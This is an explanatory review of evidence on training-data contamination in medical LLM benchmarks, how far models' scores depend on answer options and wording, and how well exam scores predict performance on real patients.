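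Medbullets, one of MedQA's source websites, publishes an explanation of every option with each question. A web crawler could therefore collect the question, the answer and the explanation together.

The downloadable benchmarks are further copies of the questions, and research papers print examples from them. Nananukul and Kejriwal put their question sets online with all their models' responses, which lets others check the work but adds another copy.

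Tuning on the training items is legitimate, but it can also expose a model to questions that closely resemble test items.

PubMedQA's answers can also leak through the abstracts it uses. PubMed publishes these in full, including the conclusions that the test hides, which *Jev in Medicine* (2026) notes reveal the answer. Models trained on PubMed text, such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, may therefore have seen those conclusions.

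### Seeing an item, remembering it and using the memory

A model that has seen an item may not remember it, since models retain little of their training text word for word. And remembering an item raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. If a model answers a share m of the items from memory, always correctly, and would have had an accuracy of a on them without it, then

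points gained = m × (1 − a)

Memorizing test questions can raise a weak model's score much more than a strong one's. Suppose a model remembers the answers to half the items. If it would have got 60% of those right anyway, memory adds 20 points to its overall score. If it would have got 90% right, memory adds only 5.

On single-fact questions, it is hard to tell whether a model remembers the question or knows the medicine. A model that learned from a MedMCQA question which nerve is involved in meralgia paraesthetica has still learned a true fact. Memorization is more of a problem on MedQA, because its cases are meant to test whether a model can diagnose a patient it has not seen before.

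### Searching the training text

The most direct test is to search the training data for the benchmark's questions. Singhal and colleagues did this for the general model underlying Med-PaLM 2. They counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or a run of at least 512 characters, appeared in any training document.

| Benchmark | Overlapping items | Accuracy on those items (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
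|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 91.7 | 85.3 |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | 75.0 | 70.5 |
| PubMedQA | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 66.7 | 74.1 |

Only the MedMCQA comparison includes enough questions to be informative. Med-PaLM 2 scored 4.6 points higher on the overlapping questions than on the rest (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.7). Leaving out the overlapping questions would lower its MedMCQA score by about one point, from 71.5% to 70.5%. Even this difference may not be due to memorization, because questions that appear widely may also test better-known facts.

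The rule flags short questions more easily than long ones. A short MedMCQA stem such as "Scrub typhus is transmitted by" can match an ordinary textbook sentence. A long MedQA case has to match for hundreds of characters, so one edited word in the middle can keep a copy from being detected. Reducing the required run to 120 characters raised the overlap on MedQA from 0.9% to 11.15%, and the differences in accuracy stayed similar. Some of the extra matches may be stock phrases, such as a list of normal vital signs.

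The search covered questions without their answers, so it could not show how often the model had seen a question together with its answer. It also covered only the general model's training text, not the MedQA and MedMCQA training items that Google later used to tune Med-PaLM 2.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026), which introduces a medical model, compares the test questions with the model's tuning data and finds that at most 0.24% of the eight-word sequences overlap on each of the three benchmarks. This is reassuring about the tuning data, but the comparison does not cover the much larger body of text on which the underlying model was trained.

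### Asking a model to complete an item

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they look for signs of memorization in the responses. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the first half of a question and had it write the rest. They counted the result as a near-exact match if fewer than 5% of the characters differed from the real second half.

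When Nori, King and colleagues asked GPT-4 to complete official USMLE practice questions, it never reproduced even half of the missing text. On SQuAD 2.0, a general reading benchmark, it reproduced 17% of questions with 99% overlap. The method can therefore detect memorization, but the USMLE result is weak evidence about MedQA, whose questions come from other websites. Nori, King and colleagues also point out that failing to complete a question does not prove that the model never saw it.

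Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a similar test on the benchmarks themselves. They gave twelve models the first half of 180 questions, 70 each from MedQA and MedBullets and 40 from MedMCQA, and had them complete the rest. One prompt named the dataset and asked for the exact wording, while the other called the text a medical examination question. Naming the dataset should help a model that has memorized it, but the completions' average similarity to the real text was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without it, on a scale of 0 to 100. Only 10 of the 2,160 completions with the name matched the real text almost word for word.

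This is good evidence that the models can't reproduce the questions from memory, but they could still recognise a question and recall its answer. Similarly, a student who has used a question bank may be unable to write out a case from it but remember the answer on seeing the case again.

### Guessing a hidden option

Another test hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to supply it. Most questions have many plausible wrong answers, so an exact match is a fairly good sign that the model has memorized the question. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 recovered the hidden option for 5.6% of MedQA test items and Llama 3 for 3.1%. In an earlier study that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite, GPT-4 did so for 57% of MMLU items.

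The MedQA rates may be somewhat too low. The four-option version omits one of the original wrong options, so a model that had memorized the website's full list might supply the omitted option and fail the test. This could hide perhaps half of the successes, but even after correcting for that, GPT-4's MedQA rate would be far below its MMLU rate.

Deliberate fine-tuning seems to produce stronger signs of memorization. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on medical question benchmarks regenerated 14% to 21% of the answer options that the researchers had removed.

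In a related test, the data contamination quiz, the model must pick the original question out of a set that includes reworded copies. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used it on Polish specialist examinations and found negligible contamination. The quiz prompt normally includes the dataset's name, but these questions had no well-known name, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be for MedQA.

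### Reconstructing a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal's main test of memory works in reverse:

1. The prompt gives the model an item's options and the type of examination they come from, but not the stem.
2. The model writes the question that it thinks the options belong to. The prompt asks for as short a question as possible, with no invented details about the patient.
3. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compares the result with the real question and judges whether both test the same thing.

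They ran this on 2,576 items from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. The set excludes PubMedQA, whose options are always the same three words and so give no clue to the question. For each model, they compared accuracy on the items it had reconstructed with accuracy on the rest, both with the options shown and with them withheld, when the model had to write its own answer. The table gives results for five of the twelve models and the average for all twelve, in per cent.

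| Model | Items reconstructed | Accuracy with options: reconstructed / rest | Accuracy without options: reconstructed / rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8 | 94.0 / 88.0 | 68.1 / 58.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 93.2 / 88.6 | 74.0 / 63.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 92.3 / 88.0 | 70.7 / 57.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9 | 92.8 / 84.6 | 62.3 / 45.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 74.5 / 61.6 | 43.1 / 28.8 |
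| Average of twelve | 18.0 | 88.4 / 81.0 | 62.9 / 48.4 |

Every model did better on the items it could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them. Models that reconstructed more questions also tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.87). Both results could reflect memorization.

But most correct answers were on items that the model could not reconstruct. The models correctly answered between 55.9% and 71.0% of all items without being able to reconstruct them, and both reconstructed and correctly answered another 6.9% to 25.2%.

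The judge seems reliable enough for these comparisons. It accepted 119 of 120 full paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs. On 519 harder pairs, it agreed 93.3% of the time with raters that were copies of Claude Opus 5.5. That model is from the same developer as the judge and may make the same mistakes. The human expert in the study reviewed verdicts on written answers, not on reconstructions.

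A successful reconstruction is harder to interpret, because a model with enough medical knowledge can often infer the question from the answer options. For example, the options for the MedQA item about the man with ALS include mutations in the genes SOD1 and SMN1. Anyone who knows what those genes do would guess that the question is about a motor nerve disease, and probably about its cause. Better models have learned more of these associations, which would also explain why they reconstruct more questions.

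Several of Nananukul and Kejriwal's results support this explanation. Two raters, again copies of Claude Opus 5.5, read 120 accepted reconstructions and judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge. They found no distinctive detail of the original in any of the 120. The absence of such details is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt told the models to leave out patient details.

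The age of the items also made no difference. The twelve models reconstructed an average of 20.0% of MedQA items and 20.1% of MedBullets items, although MedQA has circulated for longer.

Another check compared different models on the same item. A model that had reconstructed the item was about as likely to answer it correctly as one that had not (the odds were 1.07 times as high, well within chance). The 7.4-point gap therefore seems to arise because some items are easier both to reconstruct and to answer. This check does not fully rule out memorization, because all twelve models may have memorized an item with many copies on the web, and comparing them with one another would not reveal that.

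Familiarity with the questions does not explain why large models beat small ones. On the questions that only the larger of a developer's two models answered correctly, the larger model's reconstruction rate averaged 6.5 points below its usual rate.

### MedBullets: newer questions from one of MedQA's sources

A model can't have memorized a question that didn't exist when its training ended, so lower accuracy on newer questions than on older ones may be a sign of contamination. Chen and colleagues built MedBullets from 308 questions that the Medbullets website posted between April 2022 and December 2023. MedQA includes questions collected from the same site in March 2021, but none of these 308.

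GPT-4 scored 78.6% on the four-option MedQA and 66.2% on the newer four-option MedBullets, a drop of 12.4 points. All seven models tested except MedAlpaca scored lower on MedBullets. MedBullets contains only Step 2 and Step 3 questions, but this does not explain the drop, since GPT-4 scored slightly higher on MedQA's Step 2 and 3 questions (79.6%) than on its Step 1 questions (77.8%).

Chen and colleagues attribute the greater difficulty to the questions being recent. The newer questions may also be harder in themselves. They are longer on average, and the team removed the images, which may have left some cases incomplete. Nobody has compared the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to the same students or doctors.

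The fourteen models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study help separate the effects of novelty and difficulty. All came out in July 2024 or later, at least seven months after the last MedBullets question appeared, so both question sets could have been in their training data. Yet each model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on MedBullets. Novelty can't be the main reason for these gaps, unless models do better on the older questions because the web holds more copies of them. Greater difficulty is the simpler explanation, and it probably accounts for much of GPT-4's drop too.

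Comparing large and small models doesn't show clearly whether memorization explains the lower scores on the newer set. If it did, large models should lose more, because they can store more text. The six larger models lost less, an average of 7.7 points compared with 12.3 for the six smaller ones. But for a model that started near 100%, even a small drop in points can be a large increase in errors. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate doubled, from 5.3% to 10.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose by about a third, from 32.5% to 42.6%.

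### Questions that models are unlikely to have seen

Nori, King and colleagues bought 2,173 official USMLE self-assessment questions, which are behind a paywall and so less likely than MedQA to be in training data. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.7% on them, compared with 81.4% on MedQA, even though 14.4% of the official questions refer to an image or graph that it was not given. The official questions may be easier, and students may have posted some of them online. Still, the result is strong evidence that GPT-4 did not need to have seen the questions to score above 80% on this kind of examination.

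A model may have trained on questions that the researchers testing it have not looked at. When Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed Medprompt, they set aside a random 20% of each benchmark and did not look at it until the end. GPT-4 did slightly better on that 20% than on the rest, so they had not fitted the prompt too closely to the questions they could see. But the questions they set aside were as public as the others, so GPT-4 could have seen them in training.

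Recent studies with later questions give mixed results:

- *PersianMedQA* (2025) uses Iranian residency examinations from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy was about the same from year to year, including on the 2023 and 2024 questions, which most of the models could not have seen.
- *MedAgent-R1* reports 73.0% on 100 questions that physicians wrote after the team had collected its data, compared with an average of 75.1% on the established benchmarks. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is almost 9 points, so the result can't rule out a sizeable effect of memory, as the paper claims it does.
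- *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their training ended than on its full set, by at most about 4 points. The full set includes the new cases, so the gap between old and new cases must be larger.
- Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, turned published case reports into questions. GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older cases and almost 10 points less on cases published after its training ended.

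The last two results are the best evidence that models do worse on new material, but *LiveMedBench* and Wang and colleagues both name outdated knowledge as a second cause. A model whose training ended in 2024 may fail a 2025 case because the recommended treatment has changed. A better test would use new questions about long-settled medicine, such as the causes of iron deficiency, of the same difficulty as the old ones.

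### How much of the scores exposure can explain

Prior exposure seems to explain very little of models' performance on PubMedQA. A model that had memorized the abstracts' conclusions could answer from the titles alone, but without the abstracts, GPT-4 and five newer models did worse than a program that always answers "yes". The text of an abstract might trigger recall better than its title does, but the best scores have barely changed since 2023, while training sets have kept growing.

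The only direct measurement on MedMCQA is the one point from Med-PaLM 2's overlap search. Newer models may have seen more of the items, but they still answer many incorrectly, so they evidently have not learned all the public answers to the development items.

On MedQA, the reconstruction test allows a deliberately generous estimate. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 30.3% of the MedQA items. Suppose it answered all of those from memory and got every one right. To reach its overall score of 94.7%, it must then have scored 92.4% on the rest:

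(94.7% − 30.3%) / (100% − 30.3%) = 92.4%

If the two groups of items are equally hard, memory added 2.3 points. The true figure could be higher if the model recognises items it can't reconstruct. But the model would have to answer 59% of the items from memory (7.7 / 13) for memory to explain its whole lead over the human-expert score of 87%. Nothing in the completion or reconstruction tests suggests memorization on that scale.

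A gain of one to three points from having seen the questions therefore seems plausible for strong models on MedQA. That is a small part of the rise from 36.7% to 96.9%, but it is as large as the gaps between the leading models. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's 1.8-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 could come entirely from one model having seen more of the questions. Small models tuned on the training items can gain more from memorization, so their scores warrant more caution.

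A score can be a poor measure of medical ability even when contamination is low. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of contamination but still concluded that multiple-choice scores did not reliably reflect the models' competence.

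## How far scores depend on the answer options and the wording

Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options, so a model can correctly answer questions it couldn't answer without them. Researchers measure how much this affects scores by changing the options or wording while keeping the medical content the same.

### How options help

Answer options help test-takers who can rule out some wrong answers without knowing the right one, or who can't recall a drug's name but recognize it on sight. Phrasing can also give the answer away, for instance when the correct option is the most specific or repeats words from the stem. The options also show what kind of answer is expected. "What is the next step?" might call for a scan, a blood test or a drug, but if all four options are drugs, the answer must be a drug.

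Let u be the share of items that a model can answer without options, and h the share of the remaining items that it gets right once it sees them. Then

score with options = u + (1 − u) × h

This assumes that seeing the options never turns a right answer into a wrong one. With blind guessing among four options, h is 25%.

Scores also depend on the number of wrong options. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on questions with one, two or three wrong options. On MedQA, Qwen 2.5 72B lost about 7 points when a second wrong option was added and another 4 with a third. A much smaller model from the same family lost 14 and 7. The drop shrinks with each added option, so the wrong option that MedQA's makers deleted from each question would probably have lowered a strong model's score by only a few points.

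### One item changed three ways

The invented item given earlier describes a woman with heavy menstrual bleeding, small pale red blood cells and low ferritin. The correct answer is iron deficiency, and the wrong options are deficiencies of vitamin B12, folate and vitamin C.

- **Options withheld.** The test-taker has to write "iron". This is a fair question because only one deficiency fits. If the item had asked for the next step in her care, both iron tablets and tests for the cause of the bleeding would be reasonable answers, and the key would record only one of them.
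- **Correct option replaced.** "Iron" becomes "None of the other answers", which is now correct. Lack of B12 or folate usually makes red cells larger, not smaller. But lack of vitamin C can cause bleeding and reduce iron absorption, so a test-taker who expects a named vitamin to be right could make a case for it.
- **Misleading detail added.** The original options return, and the stem gains a sentence: "You recently saw a patient with similar symptoms who had vitamin B12 deficiency." Nothing about this woman has changed, so the answer is still iron.

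### Options withheld

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 items from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, first with the answer options and then without them. Without the options, the models wrote their own answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each one meant the same as the answer key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% overall, from 88.0% to 59.3% on MedQA, and from 76.3% to 40.7% on MedMCQA. Every model lost at least 23 percentage points.

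In terms of the formula, u is 50.9% and

h = (82.3 − 50.9) / (100 − 50.9) = 64%

Seeing the options let the models correctly answer almost two-thirds of the items they would otherwise have missed. Random guessing would have got a quarter of those items right, which accounts for about 12 of the 31 points.

The two medically tuned models lost the most: MedGemma 4B dropped 40.0 points and MedGemma 27B dropped 37.6. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the options, but their data only weakly support this. By the formula, h is 65% for MedGemma 4B and 73% for MedGemma 27B, against 70% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 74% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, 23.9 points, partly because it had fewer items left to recover.

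The medical models also wrote far less without answer options. MedGemma 27B went from about 1,600 tokens per item to about 180, counting both prompt and answer. The questions alone average 82 words, so it must have answered with almost no written reasoning. For the three models with the largest score drops, token counts per item fell to about a ninth or less of what they were with options, while no other model's fell below a fifth. Less reasoning could explain much of these three models' larger score losses.

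A second experiment found a much smaller effect. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite the last sentence of each question so that it made sense without the answer options. They dropped items that depend on them, such as "Which of these is false?" This removed only 14 of the 1,273 MedQA items but more than a quarter of the MedMCQA development items.

When the answer options were removed, one model matched each written answer to the closest original option. If nothing clearly matched, a second model checked whether the answer was still medically correct. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scored 94.4% on MedQA with options and 90.1% without. On MedMCQA it scored 82.5% with options and 75.8% without.

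Three models appear in both experiments. The table gives their accuracy with and without options, in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | Nananukul and Kejriwal: with / without | Cocchieri and colleagues: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedQA | 90.6 / 68.2 | 91.8 / 89.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MedMCQA | 75.5 / 42.4 | 76.6 / 69.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedQA | 85.3 / 62.0 | 85.8 / 83.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, MedMCQA | 68.8 / 34.5 | 70.8 / 65.2 |
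| MedGemma 4B, MedQA | 85.5 / 43.1 | 65.7 / 73.0 |
| MedGemma 4B, MedMCQA | 73.0 / 32.6 | 57.8 / 56.2 |

The GPT-OSS models scored almost the same in both experiments when they had the answer options, but their MedQA scores without options differed by more than 20 points between the two. Since both teams removed the options, most of that difference must come from how they posed and marked the open questions.

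Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options but kept the original wording, including phrases such as "which of the following", which left some MedMCQA questions without a unique right answer. Even if the models failed every item of the kind that Cocchieri and colleagues dropped, their 40.7% would correspond to about 57% on the rest, still far below 76.3%. On MedQA such items are too rare to matter.

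The effect of differences in marking is harder to determine. Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge compared each answer with the key alone, so it would reject a different but medically sound next step. Cocchieri and colleagues' first judge saw all the options and may have accepted vague answers. Their second judge ruled on at most 10% of the answers in each dataset, so it can't explain the whole 20-point difference. A medical expert reviewed 200 of its rulings and found about 81% fully correct and 7% partly acceptable.

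This marking may have been too generous, because all six small models in the experiment scored higher on MedQA without options than with them. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that wrong options distract small models. But a model that can write the right answer should usually be able to pick it from a list, so lenient marking is at least as likely an explanation. The true drop in scores from removing the options probably lies between the two experiments' estimates.

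Neither team gave people the same questions without options, so nobody can say how much of a model's loss of accuracy is peculiar to models. People would almost certainly lose accuracy too, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it. Suppose that without options a model fell from 95% to 70%, and doctors marked by the same judge fell from 87% to 67%. The doctors' 20-point loss would reflect the harder task and its marking, and the model's extra 5 points might reflect its greater reliance on options.

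### Options without the question

Cocchieri and colleagues also tested models with only the answer options, without the question. GPT-5-mini chose the correct option for 44.1% of MedQA items and 41.4% of MedMCQA items, compared with 25% for random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B scored between 36.6% and 39.0%.

One question hidden from GPT-5-mini described a newborn whose forefoot turned inward. The options were a foot brace, an operation to fuse joints in the forefoot, another foot operation, and reassurance. The model inferred from the options that the patient was a baby with a foot deformity, noted that the flexible kind usually corrects itself, and chose reassurance. This reasoning takes medical knowledge as well as test-taking skill.

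Another question asked how quickly alginate, a dental material, forms a gel. The model chose the right time, three to four minutes, but its reasoning was about how long a muscle relaxant lasts. Both answers count as correct in the score.

Memory could also have helped, because the prompt included the dataset's name and a statement that the model had trained on it. Inference and memory are hard to separate here, as they are in the test in which models reconstruct a question from its options. Subtracting the 44.1% from a normal score also wouldn't show how much of that score is due to clues, because a model would get many of the same items right by reading the question.

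### The right option replaced

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether that was now the right answer and approved 68 of the questions. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered the 68 questions in both forms. All six scored lower on the altered form, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points.

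Cocchieri and colleagues made a similar change to all 1,259 of their MedQA items. The table gives results from both experiments, in per cent.

| Model | Experiment | Original | Correct option replaced | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bedi and colleagues | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |
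| Llama 3.3 70B | Cocchieri and colleagues | 83.1 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cocchieri and colleagues | 91.4 | 58.1 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Cocchieri and colleagues | 94.4 | 72.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Cocchieri and colleagues | 91.8 | 73.0 | 18.8 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which truly reasons should be unaffected, because the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions. That claim is too strong, because test-takers learn to expect that one of the named answers is right, and someone could reason correctly about the patient and still choose the least bad option. The habit of choosing from the listed options would still matter in practice, since a doctor's list of possible diagnoses may not include the right one.

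Some altered items are also unfair. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100, and Cocchieri and colleagues report no such screening of their own. If a similar share of theirs were unsuitable, even a very knowledgeable test-taker could miss up to about a third of them. GPT-5-mini missed 27.6%, so its score alone is poor evidence of bad reasoning. The drops on the 68 approved items are stronger evidence, but they are imprecise because there are so few items. The 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

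Changes to the layout matter much less for strong models. GPT-5-mini scored 94.5% on MedQA when the right answer was always option D, and 93.1% when the options had no letters. Cocchieri and colleagues also count the items a model gets right in all seven of their versions, including the one without options. GPT-5-mini got 65.9% of MedQA items right in all seven. That share can't exceed its score on the hardest version, the one with a "None of the provided options" answer, which was 72.4%. Without that version, the share rises to 81.9%.

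### An organ that does not exist

Nobody can know the right answers to questions about an imaginary organ, so a score well above chance must come from something else. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, invented one called the Glianorex:

1. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases.
2. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words.
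3. The same two models wrote 488 four-option questions from the textbooks and translated them into French.
4. A range of models answered the questions without seeing either textbook.

The models averaged 63.8% without having seen the textbooks. Two physicians who had not seen them either each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, about what guessing would produce.

One question describes a man who works nights, exercises little, eats poorly and drinks alcohol. The correct option includes a supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol and a way to realign his body clock. A careful reader can match these measures to his habits without knowing anything about the organ the question is about.

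Griot and colleagues found explicit exam tactics in the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-V3. In one case, the reasoning included the claim that "highly specific answers" are often correct when the others are generic. It also contained facts about real diseases and made-up facts about the Glianorex. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when given only the options.

The experiment shows that models can do very well on multiple-choice tests of unfamiliar material. It is weaker evidence about how far this skill raises MedQA scores, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions and may have left clues that professional question writers would avoid. The models do not seem to have had an advantage on questions they wrote themselves, as GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's.

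The comparison with people is also limited because only two physicians took part, and they said the made-up terms led them to guess. More motivated test-takers might have found some of the same clues.

Models that did well on MedQA also tended to do well on the Glianorex test, with MedQA scores accounting for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores (R² = 0.595). Griot and colleagues take this as a sign that better pattern recognition may explain part of the progress on medical benchmarks. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, including medicine and reading clues, so the correlation doesn't show that pattern recognition raises MedQA scores.

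### Drug names, patient details and misleading sentences

Swapping a drug's generic and brand names, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol, should not change the answer to a question. Griot and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which such swaps lowered performance by up to 10%. That result predates current models, whose sensitivity to drug names may be quite different.

For *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023) chose 100 MedQA cases in which, according to two medical experts, the patient's sex, ethnicity and sexual orientation made no difference to the answer. They wrote 16,700 versions with different patient details, including names. Compared with a version without such details, BioLinkBERT changed up to 23% of its answers, and a second model that used a database of medical relationships changed up to 15%. Replacing "patient"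 with "person" changed only 2%. Overall accuracy changed much less, since some changes were from one wrong answer to another and some were corrections. Both models scored only about 40%, so they are a poor guide to current ones. If Vals AI's published scores include its versions with racial stereotypes, those versions can't have lowered the leading models' scores much, since these are over 96%.

Adding a misleading sentence to a question can also lower accuracy. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, BiasMedQA, which placed a sentence before each question to encourage a common error of judgement. One such sentence stated that the model had recently diagnosed a different condition in a patient with similar symptoms. These sentences lowered accuracy by as much as 26%, but by at most 10.2% for GPT-4. GPT-4's smaller loss suggests that such sentences affect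 stronger models less, though GPT-4 was released in 2023.

### Whether newer models lose less

A common objection is that these experiments show weaknesses of older models, and Bedi and colleagues' results partly support it. The two reasoning models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 8.8 and 16.2 points, while the other four lost at least 26.

The 2026 results are more mixed, and release date alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses without the answer options. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, lost the least when the options were removed. But Qwen 3.5 9B, from March 2026, lost 36.8 points, more than the 32.6 lost by Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024. On average, the larger of each developer's two models kept more of its accuracy than the smaller one, and its lead grew from 10.1 points with options to 13.4 without them.

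Guo and colleagues found that a fairly recent model still makes many errors when the right answer is replaced. They tested models on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult cases published in the medical journal *JAMA*. When "None of the Above" replaced the right answer in the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose it about 50% of the time and the older GPT-4o about 30%. GPT-5.2 chose the replacement much less often when it was "I don't know" (25%) or "I need assistance" (20%). Those options are less clearly correct, because a model might be able to tell that every listed diagnosis is wrong.

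They also report that larger models have a wider gap between their accuracy in finding the right answer when it is present and their accuracy in rejecting the other options when it is absent. This is partly because a very small model that scores near chance on ordinary questions has little accuracy to lose, so its gap can't be large. A wider gap does not by itself mean that a larger model rejects wrong answers less often.

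The way Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 may also have affected its results. Prompting it to reason step by step lowered its ordinary MedQA accuracy by 11.5 points, whereas reasoning has usually raised the MedQA scores of recent models. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol. In the experiments so far, strong reasoning models lost less accuracy than weaker ones when the right answer was missing from the options, but they still lost some.

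## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in clinical use

Developers often cite exam scores as early evidence that a model can help doctors or patients. That inference depends on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on benchmarks, illustrates the idea with a test of "intelligence". A model that does well on the test is in some sense intelligent if the test has high construct validity, but otherwise the high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

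Psychologists have long faced the same problem with questionnaires for conditions such as depression. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, borrow three kinds of evidence from them:

- Criterion validity means that scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as how often a model diagnoses real patients correctly.
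- Content validity means that the items cover the range of work that the test is meant to represent.
- Construct validity in the narrow sense means that differences in score come from differences in the ability itself. Models should then rank in much the same order on the test and in practice.

A licensing exam can work well for people without testing everything a doctor does, because medical students who pass it have usually also spent years learning to examine and talk to patients. A model can pass without any of that experience. Alaa and colleagues argue that there is no compelling reason to assume the exam serves the same purpose for models as for people.

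### What a written case leaves out

The MedQA item about a 27-year-old man with painful urination gives the test-taker, in one paragraph, most of what a doctor would have to find out in a consultation. It includes his sexual history, which he might not have volunteered, and the results of urine tests that a doctor would have had to order. The results point to chlamydia, and the test-taker chooses from four causes.

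A doctor would have to get this information and decide what else to ask. The doctor might also have to choose a treatment before the culture result came back. The patient's records could run to many pages, most of them irrelevant. He would need an explanation he could understand, including why his girlfriend should be tested, and someone would have to check later that the treatment had worked. MedMCQA's short questions leave out even more of this, and PubMedQA tests only whether a model can read the results of a study.

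*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measures how far scores fall as the task moves closer to practice. Physicians wrote 1,536 items at three levels and linked each medical claim in the marking criteria to a passage in a source text. Out of 1, ten models scored 0.975 to 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 on standardized cases, and 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory cases. The models' ranking also changed between levels.

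On the real-world cases, the models averaged 0.770 for identifying clinical information but only about 0.16 for matching it to evidence or making recommendations. Strict marking may explain some of this drop, since a sensible recommendation might not meet the listed criteria. The automatic grader also agreed with physicians less on how models applied evidence than on the other criteria. The materials are in Chinese, so the figures may not carry over to English. Even so, a model can evidently recall a guideline almost perfectly and often fail to apply it to a patient.

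### MedQA against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA's validity directly, using records from a large academic medical center:

1. They took the correct answer to each MedQA question and classified it as a drug or a diagnosis.
2. They searched doctors' notes for ten patients whose assessment and plan mentioned that drug or diagnosis.
3. They tested seven models on the questions and on the matching patients.
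4. For each model, they calculated α, its accuracy on patients whose matching question it had answered correctly.

They found that α was only slightly higher than a model's accuracy on all the patients, and concluded that a correct MedQA answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical decision. But the overall figure already includes the patients counted in α. A more informative comparison is with β, the accuracy on patients whose matching question the model got wrong. If A is the model's MedQA accuracy, and the published figures cover the same questions, then

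accuracy on all patients = A × α + (1 − A) × β

The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate β. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | MedQA | All patients | Question right (α) | Question wrong (β, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
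| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

Five of the seven models were 17 to 36 points more accurate on patients matched to questions they had answered correctly than on those matched to questions they had answered incorrectly. MedQA therefore seems to be more informative about individual topics than Alaa and colleagues concluded. Some of the difference may arise because certain diseases are easy to recognise in both exam questions and patient records.

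The other results are worse for MedQA. Even on topics where it had answered correctly, no model was right about more than 56% of the patients. The models' rankings on MedQA and on patients were also almost unrelated (a rank correlation of about zero). GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to about 0.1. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and two patients who take the same drug may need different decisions, so the experiment is better evidence that such checks are possible than that MedQA scores don't predict performance on real patients.

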